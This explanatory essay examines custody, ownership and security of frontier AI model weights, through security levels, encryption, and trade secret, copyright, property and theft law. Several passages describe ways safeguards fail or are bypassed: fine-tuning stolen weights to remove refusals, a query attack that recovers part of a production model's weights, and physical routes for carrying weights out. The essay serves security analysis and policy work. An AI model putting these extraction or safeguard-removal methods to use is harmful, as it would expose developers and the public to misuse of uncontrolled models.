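# Custody and Ownership of Frontier AI Model Weights: Who Owes the Duty to Keep Them Secure

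## Model weights, the copies that exist and the people who can reach them

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The weights, the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) and the software to run them are enough to operate the model. The company that trains a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, usually claims to own the weights but very often keeps them on someone else's machines.

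A developer might rent servers from a cloud company to store its model weights. The developer chooses the software and pays the bill, but the cloud company owns the machines. When a part fails, one of the cloud company's technicians opens the cabinet containing the weights and replaces the part. The developer has never met this technician and did not check their background. Does the technician or the cloud company owe the developer anything? If a copy of the weights gets out and someone uses it to do harm, does the technician, the cloud company or the developer owe anything to the victims, who never dealt with either firm?

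The law of bailment (the holding of another's goods), contract, employment law, negligence, AI statutes and export controls each partly determine who must keep model weights secure. They all depend on what the file is and who can get at its copies. A *host* is a company whose machines store or run weights that belong to someone else. A *custodian* is any company or individual that has someone else's weights physically within reach, whatever the law calls that position.

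### Why a copy is enough

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights because they hold the results of nearly everything expensive that goes into a model. It quoted training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival with a copy of the weights doesn't have to pay for training again or find the data and engineering tricks needed to rebuild the model. The rival still needs the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from the file.

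Most of a developer's safeguards, including request filters, logs and the power to close accounts, operate outside the model on systems the developer controls, so they don't come with a copy of the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5, the general-release version, has broader blocking filters. Anyone who had the Fable 5 weights would therefore also have Mythos 5. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and the effects of that training are in the weights. But anyone with the file can train the model further, and *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) lists such fine-tuning among the cheap uses of a stolen model.

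The developer also cannot revoke a copy as it can a password, because the file keeps working wherever someone has the hardware to run it. By 2024, RAND could cite one irreversible leak of a near-frontier model and a second that arguably qualified.

The size of the weights file is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the number of weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, or two terabytes at two bytes. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes the company's own weights as "multi-terabyte".

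The size of model weights gives some protection against theft over a network. A connection carrying a billion bits a second moves a terabyte in a little over two hours, but at ten million bits a second the transfer takes more than nine days. One of the controls Anthropic lists uses this by capping how fast data can leave sensitive environments, which makes a theft slower and easier to notice. The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a storage drive, and a drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket.

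A developer can choose to keep its model weights on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model, which spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Commercial use, however, gives developers a reason to spread the weights more widely.

### Where the copies sit

During training, the weights change constantly and stay within a small number of tightly managed clusters, as Jain and colleagues describe. The developer saves snapshots in case of a crash, and a prudent developer keeps backups of them elsewhere. Each backup needs the same protection as the original. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as one way around an otherwise sound security system.

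Researchers then make variants. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, calls for developers to keep an inventory of them: "helpful-only" versions that staff use in safety tests and that lack the usual refusals, and models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. Each variant is a separate file, and some are more dangerous than any model the public can use.

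Releasing a model creates more copies of its weights. According to Jain and colleagues, developers replicate the finished weights across rented accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and leave them loaded there for long periods. In February 2026 Anthropic offered its main commercial models directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that Fable 5 was going to the same three companies' clouds in July. These lists show where customers can buy the models but do not prove whose data centres hold the weights, because a cloud service can pass requests to machines elsewhere.

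Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance and works inside an accredited network. Anthropic stated in February 2026 that it did not monitor that usage. RAND also considers on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently and the developer's own staff may have no access to that copy.

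| Copy | Whose machines | Who may have it within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training snapshots | The developer's or a host's | Research and infrastructure staff; host technicians |
| Backups | Often a host's | Storage administrators; host staff |
| Research variants | The developer's or a host's | Researchers; some contractors; host technicians |
| Copies serving customers | Mostly hosts' | Operations staff; host staff; the landlord's staff |
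| Government or on-premises copies | The customer's, or a closed cloud | The customer's administrators; cleared host staff |

The developer's employees are the most obvious people with access, and security specialists disagree on how many of them should have it. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them is cut drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Interfaces that let staff work with the weights without being able to copy them would ease the conflict.

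Contractors and outside evaluators more often have model access, meaning they can send prompts and receive answers but cannot read the weights file. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. They did not reach the weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Evaluators may get a less restricted model than the public does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Claude models that ran without cyber safeguards in a third party's test environment and reached the open internet because of a misconfiguration there. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* commits the company to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to models and internal information than outsiders usually get, which may make the distinction between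 evaluators and insiders even less clear.

The host's staff install, repair and eventually scrap the machines. The building may belong to a separate landlord, since cloud companies and developers both lease space. The landlord's guards and engineers have no login, but they look after the doors, power and cooling, and they can stand next to the machines. RAND wrote that a well-defended developer must secure its whole supply chain, including equipment these workers may look after, such as air conditioners.

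Developers are also becoming hosts. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform. It cited the growth of its own data centres and of its bare-metal deployments (machines it runs without a cloud company's software layer).

### What encryption protects, and when

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a short secret number, can read it. It works well in storage, where a technician who steals an encrypted drive can't read the file without the key. It also works in transit, on the cables between machines and between buildings. In both cases the host can have custody of the file while the developer keeps control of it, as long as the developer holds the keys and the host does not.

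Weights are harder to protect while they are in use. To answer a prompt, a chip has to multiply and add the weights, and ordinary arithmetic requires their unencrypted values. Jain and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the serving software loads the weights into the accelerator's memory when the service starts and the chip reads them there at every step. A readable copy therefore stays in rented hardware for as long as the service runs.

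Confidential computing narrows this gap. The chipmaker builds an isolated zone, or enclave, into the processor and the accelerator. Software inside the enclave can read the weights, but the enclave blocks the cloud company's management software, which can inspect nearly everything on an ordinary machine. The hardware also encrypts the traffic between chips. It can produce a signed record of the software it is running, so the developer can release the decryption key only to a machine in the expected state. The developer then relies less on the cloud company's honesty and more on the chipmaker's engineering.

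Confidential computing does not fully remove the need to trust the host. Jain and colleagues explain that on current accelerators the enclave controls who may read the memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, because decrypting the weights at every read would be too slow. This control restricts software, but it is weaker against someone who has the hardware and the skill to examine it, and the host has the hardware. The protection also fails if any machine that takes part is left unprotected. The three researchers put the slowdown from confidential computing at roughly 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that most models serve customers without it. They have a reason to dwell on its shortcomings, since they are presenting a defence of their own, but the unencrypted memory is a fact about the chips' design.

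Even with a much better enclave, someone would still have to power the machine, replace its parts and maintain its lowest-level software while the weights are in use. A developer can limit what those people can read, but it will still need them unless it does their jobs itself.

In mid-2024 the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for weight security, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still listed it as work to be done. The more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts consulted for that paper ranked it fourth in importance among the field's tasks and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier plans, lists a study of confidential computing across all model research and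 development among the candidate projects of February 2026, but that study was not one of the two projects under way by April.

### RAND's five levels and where developers stand

RAND also created the scale that people now use to compare developers. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels, each based on which attackers a system can probably stop.

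| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs; best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; managed encryption keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outflow |
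| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the scale but call its steps WSL1 to WSL5, to set them apart from a parallel scale for know-how.

RAND's scale includes insiders only from SL3, although RAND warned that they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. At SL1, the scale treats the host as a safeguard, because keeping weights in a cloud provider's data centre counts as physical security. For a small developer, the data centre is probably more secure than the office. RAND wrote its measures for developers, so the scale is a poor guide to what a host should do on its own account.

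In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for anyone. Public estimates of the levels developers have reached since then come from people outside the companies or from the companies themselves. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers broadly at SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place, such as letting only pre-approved software run on employees' devices. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart gave a lower personal estimate, that most were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that perhaps the most advanced had begun on SL4. Thiergart pointed out that no one states the levels publicly.

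Anthropic's own account fits the lower estimate better, at least for insiders. The protections on its stronger models are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not states or "sophisticated insiders", which the company defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request time-limited access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a developer that excludes those with the best access is not claiming to meet all of SL3. Read literally, the definition might even cover the technician at the cabinet, though people dispute whether a host's employee counts as the developer's insider.

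The position had changed little by August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* said that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could hold off states or sophisticated insiders. It listed ten controls and redacted its caveats on six. Anthropic also expected protecting weights to get harder. Developers keep adding computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven, and each addition gives attackers another place to try. As developers restrict legitimate access to a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive.

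Anthropic has set a deadline of 1 July 2027 for completing a strong majority of a long list of security improvements. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future", though it had put little of that effort into the matching physical controls. Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work for a firm that sells security services to developers, argue that no company alone can deal with the threat from states.

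## What it means to own model weights

A developer that claims to own its weights may mean that it owns the drive that stores them, that it has legal rights in the information on the drive, or that particular people have promised to treat that information in a certain way. When a developer rents servers, the cloud company owns the drives, the developer claims rights in the information, and a contract between them sets out what each may do with it.

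Owning the drive that holds the weights matters least. The drive's owner can demand it back from anyone who takes it, but gains no right to use what is stored there, just as the buyer of a second-hand laptop doesn't acquire the previous owner's accounts. The right to recover the drive also doesn't help against a thief who copies the weights over a network.

Contract rights are often the most detailed, but they bind only the people who agreed to them. Suppose a host's technician sells a copy of the weights to a rival developer. The owner can sue the host if the host broke its contract, but it has no contract with the rival. To sue the rival, the owner needs a right that binds people outside the contract, which must come from trade secret law, copyright or property law.

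### Trade secrets and the owner's own precautions

Trade secret law fits weights best, partly because it protects information regardless of who or what produced it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers nearly any business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.

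The EU's trade secrets directive, also from 2016, has almost the same test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Britain adopted this definition in 2018 and kept it after leaving the EU.

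The weights of a closed model easily meet the secrecy and value conditions for trade secret protection. The owner can then sue anyone who acquires them by improper means, such as theft, bribery or a breach of confidence, and anyone who uses or discloses them knowing, or having reason to know, that they were obtained that way. American courts can order the defendant to stop and to pay damages, and can add up to twice that amount if the taking was wilful and malicious. Serious cases can also be crimes. But the right doesn't stop a competitor from independently training an equivalent model. It also weakens quickly after a public leak. The leaker remains liable, but once everyone in the field has the file, the owner has no secret left to enforce against anyone who downloads it later.

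A host that reads a customer's weights and uses them to improve its own model is clearly exposed to a claim. Carelessly leaving the weights unsecured probably doesn't expose it to the same claim, because carelessness is neither acquisition nor use and, on an ordinary reading, isn't disclosure either. In that case, the developer has to rely on its contract or on some general duty of care.

For model weights to qualify as a trade secret, their owner must take reasonable measures to keep them secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that someone who reveals a trade secret to people with no obligation of confidence loses the property right in it. A developer risks losing that right if it uploads readable weights to a host whose contract has no confidentiality term.

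A confidentiality term may not be enough. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries*, a 1991 federal appeal, Rockwell, a maker of printing presses, had given outside suppliers thousands of drawings of its parts. The suppliers had agreed to keep the drawings confidential, but many kept their copies after finishing the work. DEV argued that this was too lax for the drawings to count as secrets. Judge Richard Posner sent the question to trial, reasoning that the law doesn't demand perfect security. Every precaution costs money and gets in the way of work, so a court has to weigh those burdens against the protection gained.

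A developer with copies in several companies' clouds is in a similar position. If it sues a rival that obtained stolen weights, the rival can argue that the developer never checked the host's security, left backups unencrypted or let the host hold the keys. If the court agrees, the developer loses trade secret protection against the rival and everyone else. One lapse by a well-chosen host shouldn't have that effect, because the test is what measures the owner took, not whether they worked. For the same reason, a developer doesn't forfeit its rights by admitting that it couldn't keep out a determined state.

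The level of security that counts as reasonable will probably rise with the value of the weights and with common practice. A defendant could already point to a developer's failure to use confidential computing, and the developer could answer that it slows the model down. That answer is respectable under Posner's approach, but it gets weaker as the slowdown shrinks.

### Copyright and the missing author

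Copyright would fill some of these gaps if model weights qualified as a copyright work, which is doubtful. It doesn't depend on secrecy, so it would survive a leak, and it would give the owner a claim against some custodians. Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a business infringes if it possesses an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. A host that kept stolen weights on its servers after the owner had warned it might therefore infringe.

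Copyright in model weights is hard to claim under American law, which requires a human author. The US Copyright Office refuses to register purely AI-generated works, and the Supreme Court left that position standing in March 2026 when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Mills 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). The case concerned a picture made by an AI system, but the same reasoning applies to weights because software calculates them. Engineers choose the data, architecture and settings, but nobody chooses the individual weights. At each step of training, a program takes a small batch of examples, computes which small change to each weight would most reduce the model's error, and makes that change.

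Object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, has copyright even though a machine produces it from a programmer's source code. A developer could cite this to support copyright in weights, but object code translates something the programmer wrote, whereas the developer runs training because it can't write the weights itself. Spending money on training doesn't create copyright in the United States either, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that labour without creativity isn't enough.

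Developers have a better argument in Britain. When a computer generates a work with no human author, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author. The government has consulted on abolishing this rule. The EU's separate database right looks less promising because it rewards investment in collecting existing data. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that investment in creating the data doesn't count.

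If weights do have copyright, the developer still has to show that it owns that copyright, rather than someone who worked on the model. Under the 1988 Act, an employer is normally the first owner of copyright in what its employees make in the course of their work. This rule doesn't cover contractors, so a careful developer has them assign their rights in writing.

### Other people's works inside the weights

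In November 2025, two courts ruled, a week apart, on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. Both courts had to say what weights are, though neither was deciding who owns them.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The training had taken place outside the UK, so Getty argued that the finished weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported and distributed. In the judgment, published by the National Archives, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of this argument. She rejected Stability's claim that only a physical object can be an "article" under the 1988 Act, holding that an electronic copy stored in a cloud can be one too. Her description of the cloud as storage "with no physical instantiation" is technically wrong, since every cloud copy is stored on physical drives, but her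 conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Getty lost on the other question, whether the weights were an infringing copy. Smith held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that these weights never had. The file for the early versions of Stable Diffusion was 3.44 gigabytes, while the dataset behind it was about 220 terabytes. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

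Smith added that if she was wrong, downloading the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, would have counted as importing an article into the UK. Using the model through Stability's website would not have, because the servers were abroad and users had model access without receiving a copy.

In December, Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal the High Court of Justice's decision in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the November 2026 Court of Appeal hearing.

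The Munich court reached the opposite conclusion. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics. The Regional Court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters, as translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), and ChatGPT had reproduced them without trick prompts. EU law has an exception that allows copying works to analyse them by computer. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025) explains that the court applied this exception to assembling the training data but not to the training itself. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a law firm's case summary.

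The two rulings conflict less directly than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests. The courts described weights very differently, but they also had different evidence. Getty didn't allege that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its pictures, and nobody proved that it had. Experts on both sides agreed that such models can memorise individual images, usually because the training data contains many duplicates. An English court with proof of a memorised work could follow Smith's reasoning and still find a copy in the weights. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the Munich court mistook an incidental by-product of training for copying and stretched the meaning of reproduction too far.

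Neither ruling gives anyone else title to a model. If GEMA's victory stands, OpenAI will still own the weights and can sue a thief for taking them, but it may not freely copy or store them. HLC reports that the Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. Because the court found that the weights contain the lyrics, the order may also limit where OpenAI can keep the weights. The order does not bind OpenAI's hosts, but a host in Germany would have reason to ask what a customer's weights contain. The EU's Court of Justice has already held, in a case about private copying, that saving a work in cloud storage reproduces it.

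### Whether a file can be property

If weights were property in the way a car is, the owner could sue for the tort of conversion, the wrongful taking or withholding of another's goods. Conversion is useful against custodians because it doesn't require fault. A warehouse that hands goods to an impostor is liable even if the impostor's papers looked genuine.

American courts have extended conversion to some electronic things. *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003) concerned the internet address sex.com. Gary Kremen had registered it with the registrar Network Solutions, which transferred it to Stephen Cohen after he sent a forged letter. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that Kremen could sue Network Solutions for conversion and that the company's good faith was no defence. The court asked whether the interest was precisely definable, whether someone could have exclusive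 possession or control of it, and whether Kremen had a legitimate claim to exclusivity.

*Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) is closer to cloud hosting. Louis Thyroff, an insurance agent, leased a computer system from the insurer Nationwide, which copied its contents to the company's central computers every day. When Nationwide ended the relationship, it took the system back and shut Thyroff out of his customer records and personal emails. New York's highest court allowed a conversion claim, but only for electronic records that it regarded as indistinguishable from printed documents, and it did not decide whether the claim covers other kinds of data. Weights fit that category awkwardly, because a model can have a trillion of them and no one would read them on paper.

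In both cases the owner no longer had what was taken. Someone who steals weights normally leaves the original in place, so a court may well find that an owner who still has the file hasn't suffered a conversion. The two cases therefore help a developer more against a host that deletes the only copy or locks the developer out during a dispute. Conversion claims face a further obstacle in California, where several leading developers are based. A state appeals court held in *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010) that the state's trade secret statute displaces conversion and similar claims that rest on the taking of a trade secret.

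English courts have been stricter. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database refused to hand it over until the publisher paid its fees. A repairer can keep a car until the bill is paid, under a right called a lien. The Court of Appeal decided that the company had no such right, because a lien requires possession and nobody can possess something intangible. The company had practical control of the data, but the judges did not treat that as possession. The decision followed an earlier House of Lords ruling that confined conversion to tangible things.

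This rule both helps and hurts a developer. In England, a host can't claim a common-law lien over weights for an unpaid bill, though a contract may let it suspend access. But the developer also can't sue the host for conversion of the file. The Getty judgment, as published by The National Archives, doesn't change the rule, because Smith held only that "possession" can have a wider meaning in the copyright statute.

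The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* removes one obstacle to owning model weights in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things in possession, which are physical objects, and things in action, which are rights, such as debts, that a person can enforce only by suing. Under the Act, a thing is not barred from being property merely because it is neither. Yang (2025) points out in *The Property Digital Assets etc Act* that judges had hinted at another category before, but that the Act was the first legislation to recognise it.

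Lawyers disagree about whether the Act created a third category of property. Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026) says it did. Hill Dickinson's *Property (Digital Assets) Act 2025* says it did not, and the Act's wording supports that view, because the Act removes a legal bar and leaves the courts to decide what qualifies. The Law Commission mainly had crypto-tokens in mind, but its *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* leaves room for "potentially other assets".

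Weights are unlikely to qualify for the new category of property. Mishcon de Reya's marks of property include exclusive control and rivalrousness, which means that one person's use of a thing prevents another's. A weights file isn't rivalrous, because a thousand people can run identical copies without interfering with each other, whereas a bitcoin's holder can spend it only once. The Law Commission provisionally concluded in its 2022 consultation that ordinary digital files would fall outside the new category for much the same reason. Even if a court included weights, the Act contains no remedies, and *Your Response* would still be an obstacle to any remedy based on possession.

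### A host with a licence

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud and also has rights to them. It owns a large share of OpenAI and has a licence to its technology. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would end sooner, in 2030 or when an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. Weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models generally did not count as research, so Microsoft's rights to them would run through 2032. However, models that OpenAI meant only for internal use or research did count as research.

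Microsoft and OpenAI amended the deal in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI may now serve its products on any cloud. The announcement does not define research or mention weights, so it is unclear whether the October wording still applies.

Microsoft may thus own the drive that holds the weights and have permission to use them, while OpenAI still owns them. OpenAI can't call authorised use misappropriation. If it thought Microsoft had exceeded its permission, the dispute would depend on the scope of the licence, and most of that text is private. Neither announcement includes a promise about security or explains what happens to Microsoft's copies after 2032.

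The licence may also let Microsoft sue a thief without waiting for OpenAI, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act defines an owner as anyone with rightful title to a trade secret or a licence in it. That definition puts OpenAI at a disadvantage too, since a defendant who attacks the precautions around the secret can look for weak points at both companies. But in the United States a non-exclusive licensee can't sue for copyright infringement, so if copyright covers weights at all, the April change probably left that claim to OpenAI.

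Microsoft uses the opposite arrangement for its own MAI models. According to *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026), customers can license and adapt the weights but may run them only in Azure. Customers have rights in the weights but not custody, so Microsoft doesn't have to rely on their servers to keep the weights secret.

### Compressed and fine-tuned copies

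A thief or a licensee can change the file, for example by compressing it. Quantisation, the most common form of compression, stores each weight less precisely. Going from two bytes per weight to half a byte cuts the file to a quarter of its size, which makes it quicker to steal and cheaper to run. Most of the stored values change, but the model behaves much as before.

Trade secret law covers compressed copies reasonably well, because the owner's right is in the information and courts don't let a defendant escape liability by making modest alterations. The EU directive also covers goods that significantly benefit from an unlawfully acquired secret. The owner still has to prove where the compressed file came from. Because it no longer matches the original byte for byte, the owner has to compare the pattern of the weights or the behaviour of the two models. A property right in a particular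 file would be less help, since the compressed version is a new file that the owner never had.

Fine-tuning makes ownership harder to assign, because the customer adds something. In one common method, the customer trains a small separate file, called an adapter, which is useless without the original weights. With this method, it is fairly easy to say that the customer owns the adapter and the developer owns the rest. In full fine-tuning, the customer's data changes the weights throughout, and nobody can separate the two contributions.

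Developers settle by contract whether a modified model counts as a derivative of the original. Microsoft's *Model Specific Terms* include conditions from Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, that define a "derivative" to include any modified or fine-tuned version of a model, whether or not the law would consider it one. Black Forest Labs therefore does not have to prove that it has copyright in the weights, and a customer who breaks the terms automatically loses its licence. But the definition binds only those who accepted it, so Black Forest Labs would have to rely on trade secret law, or on copyright if it has any, against a stranger who stole the tuned version.

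The customer may also have secrets in the same file. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Frontier Tuning* advertises a Microsoft model tuned for AT&T to analyse its 5G network. If the tuning data included confidential details of how that network runs, some of them may now be in the weights, and AT&T could have a trade secret there alongside Microsoft's. AT&T's claim to that secret would depend partly on how well Microsoft guards the file, so AT&T would need a promise of confidentiality from Microsoft as much as any developer needs one from its host.

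## Custody, possession, control and access

A developer can own weights without being able to access them, and a host can have access to weights it has no right to use. English judges dealt with a similar split between owning and holding goods, mostly in theft cases. The old common-law crime of larceny required the thief to take goods out of another person's possession without consent. A burglar plainly did this, but it was less clear whether someone who kept goods the owner had willingly handed over did too.

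The answer depended on who had received the goods. A servant who looked after a master's silver had only *custody* of it, which means having a thing within reach. The master kept *possession*, the legal status of someone who controls a thing and intends to exercise that control. A servant who ran off with the silver therefore took it out of the master's possession and committed larceny. A carrier who agreed to take goods to another town, however, received possession for the journey, so a carrier who kept them did not take them out of anyone else's possession, and the owner could only bring a civil claim.

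### The carrier who opened the package

In 1473 the Court of Star Chamber considered whether a carrier had committed larceny by taking goods entrusted to him. Quimbee's *The Case of the Carrier Who Broke Bulk* recounts that a merchant hired him to take a package of dye from London to Southampton, but he broke it open, took out the contents and hid them. Some argued that his lawful possession ruled out larceny. According to USLegal's *Carrier's Case Law and Legal Definition*, others replied that his position changed once he formed the intention to keep the goods and acted on it. Judge Chokke reasoned more narrowly that the merchant had given the carrier possession of the package but not its contents, so taking the contents was larceny.

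Most of the judges agreed that this was larceny, but the resulting rule was odd. A carrier committed larceny if he opened the package and took a handful, but not if he sold the whole package unopened. In *State v. Fairclough*, an American case from 1860, the court accepted the usual explanation that opening the package ended the bailment and left the carrier with no better claim to possession than a servant, though it called this reasoning "somewhat refined and artificial". In *Commonwealth v. Brown*, a Massachusetts case from 1808, the defendant had taken one of several parcels without opening any. One judge thought that separating a parcel from the rest was enough for larceny, and would not let the defendant rely on "this nice distinction". The court also had to consider whether the defendant was a carrier or merely the owner's servant.

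The rule also failed to cover employees who kept things they had received for their employer. In 1799 a London bank teller, Joseph Bazeley, pocketed a £100 note that a customer had paid in. The judges decided this wasn't larceny, because the note had gone straight from the customer to Bazeley and the bank had never possessed it. Parliament made embezzlement by clerks and servants a separate crime the same year. In 1857 it extended larceny to carriers and other bailees who kept the goods, whether or not they had opened the package.

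The distinction was useful. Larceny of goods worth more than a shilling could carry the death penalty, so judges had a reason not to extend the crime to every broken agreement. Possession also helped to settle who could sue if a stranger took the goods. A carrier could sue, but a servant normally couldn't.

The distinction between custody and possession now matters little in the law of theft. In England, the Theft Act 1968 treats property as belonging to anyone who possesses or controls it, or has a proprietary interest in it. Many American states have merged larceny and embezzlement into one offence. The distinction still matters in civil law, because bailment, liens and conversion all depend on possession. A technician who pulls a drive out of a server has custody of it, while the cloud company that employs the technician possesses it. In England, neither possesses the weights on the drive,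 because *Your Response* confined possession to tangible things.

Chokke's reasoning fits an encrypted file well. The host receives the encrypted file, as the carrier received the package, but the developer never hands over the readable contents. The comparison fails when someone takes the contents, because the developer still has its own copy. Conversion fails for the same reason.

### Seven arrangements compared

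Control and model access are more useful than possession for describing who can do what with weights, because possession fits files badly. *Control* is the practical power to read, copy, run or delete the weights. Someone may have only some of these powers. For example, a host that stores an encrypted file without the key can copy or delete the file but can't read or run the weights. *Model access* is only the ability to send prompts and receive answers.

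American litigators use "control" more broadly. Federal court rules require each side to hand over relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and many courts read "control" to include documents a party has a legal right to demand from someone else. A developer could therefore control weights for purposes of a lawsuit even if nobody on its staff could open the file.

| Arrangement | Custody | Control | Model access | Title |
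|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file, developer holds the keys | Host | Developer can read it; host can delete it | Nobody, until someone decrypts it | Developer owns the weights, host the drive |
| Weights decrypted in a host's processors | Host | Developer runs them; host may be able to read them | Developer and its customers | Developer owns the weights, host the machine |
| Service that the host runs in its own accounts | Host | Host | Host's customers | Developer owns the weights, host the machine |
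| Servers in a colocation landlord's building | Server operator; landlord, in a weak sense | Server operator; landlord can cut the power | Whomever the operator admits | Developer owns the weights, landlord or its own lessor the building |
| Engineer with credentials, working remotely | Host or developer; engineer only after downloading a copy | Engineer, within the limits of the login | Usually the engineer too | Developer |
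| Outside evaluator with prompts only | Host or developer | Host or developer | Evaluator | Developer |
| Model on a closed government network | Government, or its contractor or cloud host | Government and its contractors | Approved government users | Developer |

In all seven arrangements, the developer holds whatever title exists, even in those where it can't read, run or delete the copy. Title is therefore a poor guide to who can protect the weights.

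A colocation landlord houses servers that its tenants own. Its guards can reach the machines, which gives the landlord custody in a weak sense, but a tenant may lock its own cabinets and encrypt the data on its servers. The landlord can still switch the servers off or let a thief into the room, but it can't read the data.

The engineer is in nearly the opposite position. Someone who logs in from home may be hundreds of miles from the nearest copy of the weights and still be able to download it. Under the old rules, an employee doesn't even possess a laptop supplied by the employer. Those rules, made for physical goods such as silver and dye, therefore rank the engineer lowest, although a thief would learn far more from the engineer's login than from the landlord's front door key.

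An evaluator who can only send prompts has neither the weights file nor the machine that runs the model. This restriction protects the weights fairly well, but not perfectly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that ordinary paid queries could recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. The attack did not recover the rest of the weights. An evaluator can also train a different model on the answers, which may produce a good imitation but not the original weights.

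### A service the developer cannot enter

A developer that delivers weights to a host can lose control of that copy. One example is Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon sells access to models from Anthropic and other developers. In 2025, Amazon's data protection guide described a separate deployment account for each model provider in each region. Bedrock's staff owned and ran these accounts, and Amazon copied the provider's software into them. Providers couldn't enter the accounts, so they couldn't see the logs, prompts or answers.

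Amazon designed this arrangement to reassure customers, who may not want a developer reading their prompts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises them that Bedrock doesn't share their information with model providers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also describes a "zero operator access" model of data security, meaning that Amazon's own staff who operate the service shouldn't be able to access the data. However, this is subject to model-specific terms, and Amazon may store or review prompts and answers in limited circumstances.

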